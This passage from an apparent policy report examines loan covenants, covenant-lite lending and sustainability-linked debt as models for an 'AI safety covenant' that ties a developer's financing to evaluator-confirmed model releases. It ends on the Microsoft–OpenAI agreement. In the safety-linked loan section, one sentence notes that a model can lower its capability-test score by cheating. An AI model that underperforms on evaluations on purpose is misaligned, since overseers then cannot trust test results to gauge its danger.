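Both counts start from breaches that companies disclosed. In *Lender Forbearance* (2022), Bird, Ertan and colleagues instead used company accounts to work out when borrowers crossed the limits in 5,171 loans between 1996 and 2008. They counted a breach as enforced if the company reported a material violation. By that measure, they estimate that lenders enforced only 11% of breaches, with the rate ranging from 5% to 18% over time. They warn that they may have misjudged some breaches, because the parties may have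 changed a limit earlier or defined earnings in their own way. But their result agrees with what one lender wrote in 1975, that his institution refused a request, or asked for anything in return, in at most about 5% of cases.

These figures are compatible if lenders overlook or forgive most small breaches and charge for most formal ones. None of them measures the share of all breaches that lenders waive for free, because companies often have no duty to disclose a breach that had no consequences. The data are also old, and breaches have become rarer. *Losing Control?* (Griffin, Nini and Smith, 2019) found that the share of American public companies reporting a breach each year had fallen by nearly 70% in 20 years.

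A lender's decision also depends on its own finances. Banks fully waived 22% of credit-line breaches in 2005 but only 11% in 2008 and 2009, during the financial crisis, although breaches were only slightly more common. In those years, banks whose capital had weakened were less likely to be lenient. Bird and colleagues also found that enforcement peaked when credit was scarce. A borrower may therefore be treated more strictly in one year than in the next for the same breach.

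### What changes at the company

A covenant can still change how a company behaves even if the lender waives it. Sudheer Chava and Michael Roberts showed this in 2008 by comparing companies just above and just below the limits in their loans. These companies should be in similar health, so a sudden difference in their behaviour is probably due to the breach. According to Luneva, their main result was that capital spending fell by about 13% after a breach.

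The 2012 study by Nini and colleagues covers more kinds of decisions. They searched the filings of 8,945 American companies from 1997 to 2008 for the word "covenant" near terms such as "not in compliance", and found 4,412 new breaches. Most of the companies that breached were not close to collapse. Among those with a credit rating, the median was BB, and historically about 1% of BB-rated companies miss a payment within a year.

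These companies' assets grew by 10% in the year before a breach and shrank by 6% in the year after. Payments to shareholders fell by 8% in the first quarter after the breach. Among the larger companies with available data, about 1.5% forced out their chief executive in each quarter of the year before the breach. The figure rose to more than 3% in the quarter of the breach and almost 4% in the next quarter.

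A company in decline might cut spending and replace its chief executive even without pressure from a lender, so the researchers compared companies in breach with others that had similar debt, earnings and market value. Most of the effects remained. The timing also suggests that lenders played a part, since performance had been falling for at least a year but dismissals of chief executives rose only at the breach. Cash flow recovered afterwards, and the shares earned about five percentage points a year more than comparable investments, so the lenders' pressure seems to have helped shareholders too.

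Breaking a covenant can also affect the borrower's next loan. Freudenberg and colleagues examined 3,813 loans from 1996 to 2010 and found that a company that had broken a covenant paid about 0.18 percentage points more interest on its next loan. The new loan also had more covenants of the type the company had broken, with tighter limits. Companies took out these loans an average of 1,091 days after the breach, but their estimated risk of default had returned to normal after about 800 days. The researchers conclude that a breach leaves a stigma that the borrower's finances do not explain.

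### Why bonds are harder to amend

A bank loan is easy to renegotiate because the borrower can talk to all of its lenders. The loans in Roberts and Sufi's sample had between eight and nine lenders on average. A simple majority can usually approve a waiver or a minor amendment, but changing the interest rate, the repayment dates or the collateral often requires every lender's consent.

A company that has sold bonds may owe money to thousands of investors, and the bonds change hands daily. To amend a covenant, the company must find the current holders, explain the proposal and usually offer to pay for their votes. Small holders have little reason to study the proposal and would rather leave that to others. Roberts left public bonds out of his sample for this reason. Bond covenants also tend to be fewer and looser than loan covenants, and many apply only when the company takes a certain step,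 such as issuing more debt.

American law makes some changes harder still. Section 316(b) of the Trust Indenture Act of 1939 protects each bondholder's right to receive principal and interest on the due dates, and to sue for them. A majority generally cannot take this right away from a holder who does not agree. Congress wanted to stop insiders who had bought most of a company's bonds from voting to reduce what the company owed the other bondholders. The Act applies to publicly registered bonds. Companies sell many other bonds privately to large investors, but those contracts often include the same protection.

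Section 316(b) would do little for a safety covenant, because it protects payment. In *Marblegate v. Education Management* (2017), a federal appeals court held 2–1 that the section forbids changes to the core payment terms without a holder's consent, but does not guarantee that the company will still be able to pay. A majority of bondholders can usually remove covenants that don't concern payment. Companies often arrange this by offering to buy back or exchange the bonds of investors who first vote to remove them.

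Bonds still have one advantage for a safety promise, which is that a company can hardly ask thousands of investors for a waiver in secret, whereas a few banks can grant one privately. But nobody may enforce the promise. Bond contracts typically let only the trustee, who acts for the bondholders, or investors with at least 25% of the bonds demand early repayment. The trustee normally waits for instructions, and few investors would pay to find out whether an AI model had passed its tests.

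### The same process after a forbidden release

Suppose the bank in the running example learns that the developer has released its model without the evaluator's confirmation. If the loan agreement makes this an event of default, the first steps are the same as for the manufacturer. The bank can reserve its rights, refuse to lend any of the $2 billion that the developer has not yet drawn, and demand repayment of the rest. To do this, it does not normally have to prove a loss, which is the main obstacle to a claim for damages.

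The negotiation over a broken release covenant would probably go differently. The manufacturer broke its covenant because its earnings had fallen, and other lenders would have been wary of it. A developer is likely to break a release covenant when it has a new model it expects to sell, and other banks may be glad to lend to it. Bird and colleagues found that lenders were less likely to enforce covenants against borrowers with easy access to other funds.

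The developer could also repay the bank early and end the promise along with the loan. Roberts and Sufi report that most bank loans carry no penalty for early repayment. Some loans held by institutional investors carry a 2% penalty in the first year, which would be $40 million in the example. The contract could keep the promise in force for a fixed period after repayment, but the bank would then have no loan to call in and would have to go to court to enforce the promise.

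The manufacturer's breach also warned its banks before they had lost any money. An AI safety covenant is supposed to prevent a forbidden release, so the bank needs to be able to act while the model is still inside the company. Missing the deadline for submitting the model to the evaluator should therefore be a default in itself. The developer could also list every model above the named threshold in its quarterly certificate, so that leaving one out would be a default too.

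On the manufacturer's terms, the bank would receive a fee of $5 million and another $10 million a year in interest, and the model would stay on the market. Unlike the manufacturer's banks, which bore the risk they charged for, this bank would be charging for a risk that falls mostly on other people. Roberts and Sufi reason that a renegotiation must benefit both parties because either could have insisted on the existing terms, but that reasoning does not extend to people outside the contract.

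The bank could instead require the developer to withdraw the model until the evaluator has finished, or to appoint an independent safety specialist, much as Krispy Kreme brought in a turnaround specialist. Lenders have asked for changes like these when the changes made repayment more likely, but making a model safer may not have that effect. The original agreement should therefore state what any waiver must include, and rule out a waiver given in exchange for payment alone.

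If several banks share the loan, a simple majority could usually waive the safety covenant unless the agreement required every lender's consent. But requiring more votes can also prevent enforcement. Bird and colleagues found that groups of lenders with stricter voting requirements were 4 percentage points less likely to act on a breach. The agreement could avoid this by letting any one bank stop further lending after a forbidden release, while requiring every bank's consent for a waiver.

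The prospect of higher interest rates on future loans would probably not deter the developer. An extra 0.18 percentage points on $2 billion is $3.6 million a year, which is little compared with the revenue from a successful model. Future lenders might not charge even that much, because releasing a model early does not show that a company is a bad credit risk.

The developer might ask the bank to change the covenant before releasing the model, as many borrowers do. If the bank agreed, the developer could release the model without a breach. Luneva found that 42.6% of lasting amendments to financial covenants were made when the borrower had not broken any. A clause that requires an outside body's consent to waivers therefore has to cover amendments too. It should also require the developer to warn that body before repaying the loan early.

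## How competition among lenders loosens the terms

A lender can charge for a waiver only if the loan contains a covenant that the borrower can break. A company that many lenders want to fund can ask for fewer covenants, or for limits it is unlikely to reach. Companies have obtained both since the late 1990s, and economists disagree about why lenders accepted these terms and how much it has cost them.

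### What a covenant-lite loan omits

The manufacturer with the $400 million loan broke its covenant without borrowing more, because its earnings fell and its banks tested its ratio of debt to earnings every quarter. This was a maintenance covenant, a limit that the borrower must meet at regular intervals. An incurrence covenant may use the same ratio, but it applies only when the borrower takes certain steps, such as borrowing more, paying a dividend or buying another company. Under an incurrence covenant, the manufacturer's ratio could have risen from 3.6 to 5 without a breach. The covenant would have barred the company from borrowing more, but it would not have let the banks demand anything.

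A covenant-lite loan has no financial maintenance covenants, but it can still contain incurrence covenants and ordinary duties, such as sending the lender regular accounts. Even a minor duty can give a lender a lot of power. McClane (2020), in *Reconsidering Creditor Governance in a Time of Financial Alchemy*, notes that Krispy Kreme's lenders forced out its chief executive when the company's only breach was failing to send them a quarterly report.

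Covenant-lite terms appear mostly in leveraged loans, which banks arrange for companies with heavy debts or low credit ratings and then sell in pieces to investors. *Covenant-Light Contracts and Creditor Coordination* (Becker and Ivashina, 2016) puts the covenant-lite share of new leveraged loans at 25% in mid-2007, its peak before the financial crisis. This kind of lending disappeared in 2008, but by 2015 the share was 70%. The economists Prilmeier and Stulz describe the typical leveraged loan outstanding as covenant-lite.

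Terms have also loosened in private credit, in which investment funds lend directly to companies. According to Allvue's *Private Credit Monitor*, roughly half of the private loans made in 2022 and 2023 had no maintenance covenant, and the share rose further in 2024 and the first half of 2025. Allvue sells software to investment funds and relies on its own data. It counted a loan as having no maintenance covenant if it found no sign of one, so the true share may be lower.

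Lenders can also weaken a covenant without removing it. Borowicz (2021) notes that loan agreements contain more and more exceptions. For instance, an agreement might let a company count the expected savings from a merger as earnings, which lowers its debt ratio on paper.

### False alarms and missed warnings

As covenants loosened, companies broke them less often. Griffin and colleagues found a fall of roughly 70%, using SEC filings from 1997 to 2019 by 9,618 American companies outside the financial sector. The share of companies that broke a covenant was 11.8% in 1997, 18.5% in the recession year of 2001 and 5.3% in 2019, a fall of about 56% from 1997 and 72% from the 2001 peak. Over the same period, the average number of financial covenants per loan fell from about 2.75 to just over 1.5, and the room borrowers had before breaking the tightest one roughly tripled.

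The researchers compare a covenant to a medical test. A tight limit catches most companies that are in trouble, but it also catches healthy ones, and the lender then spends time and money finding out that nothing is wrong. A loose limit causes fewer false alarms but misses more real trouble. In their model, the lender and the borrower choose the limit that minimises the expected cost of both errors:

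(1 − *p*) × *F* × *C*<sub>F</sub> + *p* × *M* × *C*<sub>M</sub>

Here *p* is the share of borrowers in distress, *F* is the share of healthy borrowers that break the covenant, and *M* is the share of distressed borrowers that do not. *C*<sub>F</sub> and *C*<sub>M</sub> are the costs of a false alarm and a missed warning. Loosening the limit lowers *F* and raises *M*.

The table covers 1,000 hypothetical borrowers, 50 of them in distress. It applies the error rates that Griffin and colleagues estimated for 1997–2003, when covenants were tight, and for 2012–2019, when they were loose. The dollar costs are invented, including the $1 million for a false alarm.

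| | Tight covenants | Loose covenants |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 950 healthy borrowers | 50 | 5 |
| Warnings missed among 50 distressed borrowers | 14 | 24 |
| Total cost if a missed warning costs $3 million | $92 million | $77 million |
| Total cost if a missed warning costs $10 million | $190 million | $245 million |

Loosening the covenants avoids 45 false alarms but misses 10 more troubled companies, so it saves money as long as a missed warning costs less than 4.5 times as much as a false alarm.

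Griffin and colleagues conclude that most of the decline in covenant breaches was harmless. They counted a breach as a real warning if the lender responded by raising the interest rate, cutting the credit, demanding repayment or forcing the company to sell assets or raise capital. More than half of breaches led to none of these and were counted as false alarms. New breaches fell from 8.9% of companies a year in 1997–2003 to 1.4% in 2012–2019. Fewer false alarms account for 61% of that fall, less corporate distress for 25%, and covenants that missed real trouble for 14%.

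The sample also shifted toward larger companies, with the smallest size group falling from about half of it in 1997 to less than 10% by 2019. Large companies have always had looser covenants, partly because they borrow from larger groups of lenders, for whom renegotiating is expensive. Changes in the borrowers, lenders and loans, together with the lower rate of distress, explain about two-thirds of the decline.

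A weakness of this method is that it judges whether a warning was real by the lender's reaction. If a bank waives a serious breach for fear of losing the client, the breach counts as a false alarm. However, the researchers found that the companies they classed as false alarms had less debt and more cash than the others, which suggests that most of the labels are right.

### What looser terms did to recoveries

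Lenders lose more money when a borrower fails without the warning of a reported covenant breach. Griffin and colleagues examined 403 bankruptcies, and in about half of them the company had reported a breach during the previous year. In the rest, creditors recovered 7 to 11 percentage points less of what they were owed. The average recovery was 54%. Some companies may have failed too suddenly for any covenant to help, so the lack of warning may not explain the whole difference.

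The researchers estimate that the higher rate of missed warnings after 2012 lowered average recoveries in bankruptcy by about 3.3 percentage points. Few borrowers went bankrupt in those years, so the effect across all loans was small. They warn that the effect would grow if bankruptcies rose.

### Investors who would rather not negotiate

Other researchers attribute looser terms mainly to the investors who supply the money. Banks held only about 10% of new leveraged loans in 2014. The largest buyers are collateralised loan obligations (CLOs), which pool many loans and sell investors claims on the pool. Mutual funds and hedge funds buy most of the rest.

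When a borrower breaks a maintenance covenant, these investors have to agree on a response. Becker and Ivashina argue that this is hard for a large group with different interests. For example, a CLO manager may gain from delaying a restructuring, while a mutual fund manager does not. Such investors would rather buy loans that seldom need renegotiating. In the data, money flowing into CLOs and loan mutual funds explains about half of the variation in the covenant-lite share over time.

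They also tested whether borrowers drove the change, since the financial crisis might have taught companies to value their freedom more. If so, companies should have become willing to pay more for covenant-lite loans. In the first years after the crisis, companies that refinanced with a covenant-lite loan did pay about 0.7 percentage points more interest than those that kept their covenants, but the difference later fell to zero.

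McClane worries more about monitoring. A bank that sells most of a loan to CLOs bears little of the loss if the borrower fails, so it has less reason to intervene. In his data on breaches from 2008 to 2018, companies whose debt had mostly gone to CLOs showed few signs of pressure from lenders when lenders had historically stepped in, while many other leveraged borrowers still did. He adds that competition between banks and other lenders has shifted bargaining power to borrowers.

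Regulation may also have contributed. Prilmeier and Stulz argue in *The Cov-lite Liquidity Advantage* (2026) that after the crisis regulators made it harder for banks to keep leveraged loans, so banks favoured covenant-lite loans, which are easier to sell. The covenant-lite share rose more at banks that faced stricter rules or had failed a regulator's stress test.

But a company with a covenant-lite loan often has another loan with covenants. A typical leveraged borrower takes out a term loan, which it receives all at once, and a revolving credit line, which it can draw on and repay as it likes. When the magazine publisher Time Inc. separated from Time Warner in 2014, for instance, it arranged a $700 million term loan for investors and a $500 million credit line. For *Concentration of Control Rights in Leveraged Loan Syndicates*, Berlin, Nini and Yu (2019) read the contracts for 946 such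 deals from 2005 to 2014. By 2014, about 35% of deals had maintenance covenants on the credit line but not on the term loan. Fewer than 2% of deals had no maintenance covenants on either.

In these split deals, the credit line's lenders, mostly banks, can waive or amend the covenants without asking the investors in the term loan. Borrowers in these deals broke covenants as often as other companies did, so the covenants still had some force. The arrangement also avoids expensive negotiations. Between 2006 and 2010, borrowers with investor-held loans paid more than three times as much as other borrowers to amend a loan after a breach.

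This finding resolves part of the dispute, because researchers who look only at term loans can conclude that covenants have vanished when a few banks still hold them. Griffin and colleagues looked at each company's whole loan package and found that the growth of investor-held loans could not explain why covenants had loosened overall. Yet they do not rule out investor demand. After 2012, when interest rates were low and credit was plentiful, lenders and borrowers became more willing to accept covenants that might miss real trouble, and this change remained after the researchers adjusted for the changing mix of companies and loans. McClane's findings also suggest that a bank may not use a covenant it holds.

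### Would a lender that asks for a safety covenant lose the deal?

The closest evidence comes from 2014, when American regulators clarified their guidance on leveraged lending. This made it harder for banks to offer covenant-lite loans but did not bind other lenders. *Do Banks Compete on Non-Price Terms?* (Abuzov, Herpfer and Steri, 2023) compares companies that had previously borrowed from banks with companies that had borrowed elsewhere. The bank borrowers became about 37% more likely to change lenders, and the extra moves were only to lenders that offered covenant-lite loans. Banks kept some customers by cutting interest rates by 0.49 percentage points relative to other lenders, but still lost about 1.2% of the market.

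Some borrowers leave over covenants, and others stay if the loan is cheap enough. The study looked at financial covenants and did not include one on releasing AI models, so applying its findings to an AI developer that many financiers want to fund is an inference.

The discount would probably have to be much larger to persuade a developer to accept a safety covenant. On the $2 billion loan in the running example, 0.49 percentage points is worth $9.8 million a year. If a delayed release cost the developer $3 million a day, a year's discount would cover just over three days of delay. A developer that expected to pass the evaluator's tests on time might still accept, since it would expect to lose little, but one that expected to fail would go to another lender. Lenders that insisted on a safety covenant could therefore end up funding only the developers that needed it least. Abuzov and colleagues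 found a similar pattern: financially weak companies, which had the most trouble meeting covenants, were more likely to switch to non-banks or stop borrowing in this market.

The form of the promise may make investors more willing to accept it. A ban on releasing a model without confirmation works like an incurrence covenant, because the developer can break it only by acting. Investors who dislike frequent negotiations might accept such a ban even in a covenant-lite loan. A duty to submit models for testing every quarter is closer to a maintenance covenant, and investors would probably resist it more.

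The developer could also put the safety covenant only in its credit line, so that a few banks would hold it while other investors lent on looser terms. This would make waivers easier to negotiate but weaken the threat behind the covenant. A developer with plenty of cash might not have drawn on the line, so the banks would have no loan to call in. In some split deals, the investors in the term loan can demand repayment only after the banks do.

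A lender would also choose a looser safety covenant than the public would want. In the table, loose covenants are cheaper when a missed warning costs $3 million, and tight ones are cheaper when it costs $10 million. If the lender bore $3 million of the damage from a dangerous release and outsiders bore $7 million, it would choose the loose covenant even though the tight one would cost less overall. Competition makes this worse, but a lender with no competitors would have the same incentive.

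Lenders do sometimes win stricter terms in a competitive market. 9fin's *US Covenant Trends Report H1 26* (2026) reports that several protections named after past disputes are nearly standard in American leveraged loans. One of them, the J.Crew blocker, stops a borrower from moving valuable assets out of its lenders' reach, as the clothing company J.Crew did. If every lender asks for the same clause, a borrower can't avoid it by switching lenders. A safety covenant could spread the same way, but lenders adopted these clauses to protect their own money, and they might not all ask for a safety covenant until an AI accident has cost them money.

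Loan terms also change with market conditions. *European Leveraged Loans Loan Covenant Trends Q1 2026* (Gray, 2026) reports that European loan terms were permissive in 2025 but tightened in early 2026, when markets became volatile. A lender would have its best chance of obtaining a safety covenant then, but the developer could repay that loan early and replace it once money was plentiful again.

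## Interest rates tied to targets: the record of sustainability-linked debt

The covenants in the last two sections protect the lender's own money. Hundreds of companies have also taken on sustainability-linked debt, which consists of loans or bonds that include a promise meant to benefit the public, usually a cut in greenhouse gas emissions. This debt is probably the closest existing model for a safety covenant. If the company misses its target, its interest rate rises, most often by 0.25 percentage points. The increase, called a step-up, is automatic, so it does not depend on a lender's willingness to enforce the promise.

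### How the step-up works

The borrower chooses an indicator, a target and a date, and an outside firm usually checks the result. In October 2020, for example, the Italian energy company Enel sold a seven-year bond that paid 1% interest. Enel promised that renewable sources would make up 60% of its generating capacity by 2022. Missing the target would have raised the rate to 1.25% until the bond matured, but Enel reached 63%.

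The issuer of a green bond must spend the money on environmental projects, but the interest rate does not depend on the results. The issuer of a sustainability-linked bond can spend the money on anything, and the target usually applies to the whole company. The sustainability-linked approach is more useful for AI safety, because a developer could spend a loan reserved for safety work on its safety team while using other money to build and release a dangerous model.

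A step-up of 0.25 percentage points on a €1 billion bond costs €2.5 million a year. If the bond runs for ten years and the target date falls at the end of the sixth, the company can lose at most €10 million. Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues (2024), in *The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, give the condition under which this is enough to change a company's behaviour:

*G* × (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + *R*) > *f*

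Here *G* is the total penalty, *p*<sub>1</sub> is the chance of meeting the target if the company makes an effort, *p*<sub>0</sub> is the chance if it does not, *R* is the interest rate and *f* is the cost of the effort. Suppose new equipment would raise the chance from 20% to 80%. Ignoring the interest rate, the company expects to save 60% of the €10 million penalty, or €6 million. It would buy the equipment for €5 million but not for €50 million. The penalty would have to exceed €83 million, a step-up of about 2.1 percentage points, to justify spending €50 million.

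Actual penalties are much smaller. *Pricing of sustainability-linked bonds* (Feldhütter, Halskov and Krebbers, 2024) reports that the food company General Mills had a linked bond and a linked loan in 2021, and that missing the targets on both would have raised its interest bill by 0.52%.

### Whether issuers can profit from missing a target

Some investors accept a lower interest rate on linked bonds because they want to support the target. If the discount is worth more than the penalty, the company saves money even if it does nothing to meet the target. *Who pays for sustainability?* (Kölbel and Lambillon, 2022) matched 145 linked bonds with ordinary bonds from the same companies. The linked bonds saved their issuers an average of $7.1 million, while the average maximum penalty was $4.1 million. For 64 of the bonds, the saving exceeded the maximum penalty.

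The $7.1 million figure is based on an average yield difference of 0.09 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The difference was larger and significant after the researchers adjusted for changes in interest rates and credit risk, but they found no significant discount on bonds issued in 2022.

Feldhütter and colleagues dispute the result. The ordinary bonds in that comparison were on average about a year and a half older, and market conditions had changed in the meantime. When they compared bonds of the same company on the same day, the label itself lowered the yield by only 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points, and investors paid less for the possible penalties than the total of those penalties. Same-day comparison is the more reliable method, so a general "free lunch" for issuers looks unlikely.

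But they also found that the targets were easy to meet. Using the companies' past figures, they estimated that the average chance of missing a target was between 14% and 39%. The higher estimate assumes that companies continue as before, so even without extra effort they would have had, on average, a 61% chance of meeting a target.

Another test, by Berrada and colleagues, compared each linked bond's price with a lower and an upper limit. The bond should be worth at least as much as an otherwise identical one that never pays the penalty, and no more than one that is certain to pay it. Of the 146 bonds they could price, 36% sold above this range and 53% below it. The measure is probably noisy, since only about a tenth of the bonds fell inside the range, but those priced above it did tend to fall in price over the next 20 trading days.

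They also found that issuers' emissions per unit of revenue fell six to seven percentage points a year faster than those of other companies. This is the best evidence that linked bonds work, but the ratio falls when revenue rises, even if emissions stay the same, and the effect on total emissions was unclear. Companies that already planned to cut emissions may also have been more likely to issue the bonds.

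Sustainability-linked loans are harder to study because the parties often keep the terms private. In a 2022 study, Sehoon Kim and colleagues found that many borrowers disclosed little about their targets, and that these borrowers' environmental and social ratings tended to get worse after signing.

### Late target dates and early repayment

A company can reduce the penalty by choosing a late target date, since the higher rate applies only after that date. The cement maker Holcim agreed to a step-up of 0.75 percentage points, three times the usual size, on an €850 million bond. But the target date is 2030 and the bond matures in 2031, so Holcim would pay the higher rate for about a year, at a cost of roughly €6 million.

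*Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Ul Haq and Doumbia, 2022) found the same pattern in 208 bonds. When missing the target raised the interest rate, the target date came on average 57% of the way through the bond's life. When meeting the target lowered the rate, the date came 36% of the way through, so that the company could benefit from the lower rate for longer. A penalty 0.25 percentage points larger was associated with a target date later by 11% of the bond's life.

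On a ten-year, €1 billion bond with a typical target date, a step-up of 0.25 percentage points would cost an issuer that missed its target €10.75 million in total. Doubling the step-up would raise the total to €21.5 million, but only to €16 million if the target date were also 1.1 years later.

Some companies also keep the right to repay the bond early, close to the target date. A company that expects to miss its target can then repay before most of the higher interest payments fall due. Ul Haq and Doumbia found that companies with high carbon emissions tended to choose later target dates, while companies with low credit ratings were more likely to include these repayment options.

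### Enel's missed target

Enel had also promised to emit no more than 148 grams of greenhouse gases per kilowatt-hour of electricity in 2023. It reported 229 grams for 2022, so it had to cut that figure by 35% in a year. It cut it by about 30%, to 160 grams, and blamed the miss on higher coal generation after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

In April 2024 Enel told its investors that it would pay the higher rate. Energy Connects' *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds* reports that the step-up of 0.25 percentage points applied to €5.75 billion of euro bonds and also affected $4.75 billion of dollar bonds. No investor had to threaten Enel or negotiate with it. The explanation about the war made no difference, though a bank asked for a waiver might well have accepted it.

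The amount was small, about €25 million a year or 0.44% of Enel's interest costs, according to Feldhütter and colleagues. The research firm CreditSights had estimated a total of €107 million by the time the bonds matured, which it said would "barely move the dial", The Star reported in *More ESG bond-risk trigger events likely* (2023).

The same miss raised the rate on Enel's €13.5 billion bank credit line by even less, 0.05 percentage points, or €6.75 million a year if Enel had borrowed the full amount. BNN Bloomberg (2024) described the credit line as the first sustainability-linked loan known to face such a penalty.

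The Greek utility Public Power Corporation had to pay bondholders more before Enel did. It missed a 2022 target on €775 million of bonds, and S&P Global (2023) reports that the interest rate rose by 0.5 percentage points, which cost about €4 million a year.

### The market in 2025 and 2026

New sustainability-linked loans fell by $279 billion in 2025, and the number of deals fell by 42%, to 486 (Byrne, *Sustainable Lending Weathers Market Slowdown*). Sustainability-linked bonds and loans together fell by 54% year on year in the first half of 2026 (ING, 2026). Green bond issuance, meanwhile, reached a record $193 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (ESG Today, *Green Bond Issuance Hits New Record in Q2 2026*, 2026). Investors therefore still want environmental debt, but less of the kind that penalises borrowers for missing targets.

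Some borrowers have removed the targets from existing loans. Ford did so in April 2026 for credit lines worth $18 billion, according to LMA's *Global Sustainable Finance*. GTR's *Trafigura stops tying loan pricing to sustainability targets* reports that the commodity trader Trafigura has also stopped tying its loan rates to targets, while its competitor Louis Dreyfus still ties the rates on all its committed credit lines to them. A third trader, Bunge, had a $3.5 billion credit line with a "sustainability option", but it and its lenders had not yet agreed on any targets.

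Standards have risen as the market has shrunk. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Sustainability-linked loans market* (2025) reports that practice has improved since the regulator raised concerns in 2023, though it still has some doubts about incentives. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that updated industry principles have dropped a rule that let older loans keep their label under the version in force when they were signed. This makes it less certain which older loans still qualify.

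Stricter standards can also drive borrowers away. GlobalCapital's *Turkish banks ditch sustainability-linked loans after lenders tighten standards* reports that Akbank instead chose a loan that restricted how it could use the money, and that other banks might drop the label altogether.

### A safety-linked loan

Suppose the developer in the running example agrees to a step-up on its $2 billion loan. A score on a capability test would be a poor indicator, because a model can get a lower score by cheating. The interest rate could instead depend on whether the developer submitted every model above the cyber threshold on time, gave the evaluator the agreed access and waited for confirmation before release. The target would be full compliance every quarter.

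A developer that already does all this would meet the target easily. An easy target would be a serious flaw in a loan tied to emissions, because the aim there is to make companies improve. A loan tied to safety would still be useful, because it would make dropping current practices later more expensive for the developer, as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

The evaluator may not know about a model that the developer never submitted, so an auditor should compare the list of submitted models with the developer's records of large training runs. The evaluator and the auditor should both report directly to the bank, and the developer should need the bank's consent to replace either.

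The record of linked bonds suggests some further terms. The checks should begin in the first quarter, so that the developer can't put off the test until the loan has almost ended. The higher rate should last until the loan matures, even if the evaluator later approves the model. Each further breach should add another step-up, since a developer already paying the higher rate would otherwise face no further penalty. If the developer repays early after a breach, it should owe the rest of the extra interest at once.

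The right size for the step-up depends on how much the developer gains by not waiting. The table assumes that a delay costs the developer $3 million a day, that the loan has three years left and that the auditor would detect 80% of unconfirmed releases. It uses the condition from Berrada and colleagues, without the interest rate, to show the longest delay the developer would accept to avoid the step-up.

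| Step-up, in percentage points | Cost over three years | Longest delay the developer would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, as on Enel's credit line | $3 million | Less than 1 day |
| 0.25, as on Enel's bonds | $15 million | 4 days |
| 0.5, as on Public Power Corporation's bonds | $30 million | 8 days |
| 1.875 | $112.5 million | 30 days |

The developer might wait longer to protect its reputation, since the bank or the auditor could make the breach public. But if the evaluator needs a month, the step-up would have to be about seven times the usual size for the money alone to make the developer wait. Courts might consider a step-up that large a penalty and refuse to enforce it.

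The developer would also have little financial reason to agree to it. *The design flaw in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Lefournier, 2023) argues that companies cannot significantly lower their cost of capital by adjusting the size or timing of the step-up. Even if the label reduced the interest rate by 0.02 percentage points, the developer would save only $400,000 a year on this loan. It would need another reason to sign, such as recognition from a customer or regulator.

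### When a penalty becomes a fee

Putting a price on a breach may make it seem acceptable. In an experiment published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had six Israeli day-care centres fine parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra childcare. A developer's managers could similarly treat the interest-rate step-up as the price of an early launch.

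An interest penalty could also never be high enough to stop some releases. The table covers a developer that only has to delay its release. But if the evaluator concludes that the safeguards do not work and the developer cannot fix them, the developer loses $3 million a day, or about $1.1 billion a year, for as long as it holds the model back. A year of these losses would exceed half of the loan.

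The step-up is therefore better suited to the duties to submit models and provide access. The contract should also treat a release without confirmation as an event of default, and state that paying the higher rate does not excuse it. The bank could still waive the default and collect the extra interest, which would again let the company release a model by paying more. An outside body should therefore have to approve any waiver, or any amendment like Ford's, as with an ordinary safety covenant.

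### Who should receive the money

A lender earns more when the borrower misses its target. On the day Enel announced the interest rate increase, one of the affected bonds outperformed a comparable Enel bond without the target. Some analysts consider the extra interest an advantage, because it compensates investors if a company that falls behind on its climate goals becomes a riskier borrower.

A safety covenant that raised the interest rate after a breach would give the bank a reason to look for breaches, which most lenders lack when the harm falls on other people. But once the developer had broken the promise, the bank would have less reason to demand that the developer withdraw the model. The bank would also gain nothing from helping the developer comply.

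The contract could require the developer to pay the money to a third party, such as a public fund for defending hospitals against cyberattacks. The developer would pay the same amount, so its incentive would not change. Some linked bonds already require the company to donate money or buy carbon offsets if it misses its target. Feldhütter and colleagues found that investors accepted a yield about 0.02 percentage points lower on these bonds, even though they would receive nothing if the company missed its target.

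The bank would then lose its reason to look for breaches. The contract could let the bank keep enough of the money to pay for the audits, and give the fund its own right to see the auditor's reports and claim the rest. The evaluator and the auditor should receive none of the money, because they would otherwise earn more by finding a breach.

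## Investors and lenders: the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement and other financing

The bank loan in the running example is invented, and no AI developer is known to have signed one like it. The closest real contract is OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which has invested $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019. For almost seven years, the agreement contained a term that depended on how capable OpenAI's models became. The term limited what Microsoft would receive but not what OpenAI could release, and the companies removed it in April 2026.

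The first version of the contract became public as evidence in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The later versions are known only from the companies' statements and from leaks.

| Date | Main term | How it became known | Microsoft's safety right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The licence excludes artificial general intelligence (AGI) | OpenAI's announcement, later a court exhibit | None known |
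| 2021 | A joint board reviews powerful models before release | Microsoft's statement in 2023 | A part in the review; any power to block a release is not public |
| 2023 | AGI depends on about $100 billion in profits | Leak | None known |
| October 2025 | A panel verifies AGI; the licence covers later models with "safety guardrails" | Companies' announcement | Unclear; the duty may fall on Microsoft |
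| April 2026 | The AGI clause ends; the licence is non-exclusive and runs to 2032 | Companies' announcement | None listed |

### What OpenAI offered its first investors

OpenAI's founders discussed a term similar to the example before they had a company. In November 2015 Sam Altman suggested bylaws that would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. He also wanted the researchers' employment contracts to mention the rule. His email is one of the trial exhibits in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*.

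In the terms it drew up for private investors in 2018, OpenAI warned them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". OpenAI's mission would take precedence over profit, and the directors of its non-profit parent would owe duties only to the non-profit. An investor who accepted these terms could hardly complain if OpenAI delayed a product to make it safer, but had no right to demand a delay.

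### A licence that ended at AGI

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and received a licence to some of its technology, excluding AGI. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes the contract's definition: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when the company had built such a system. OpenAI had insisted on excluding AGI, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*.

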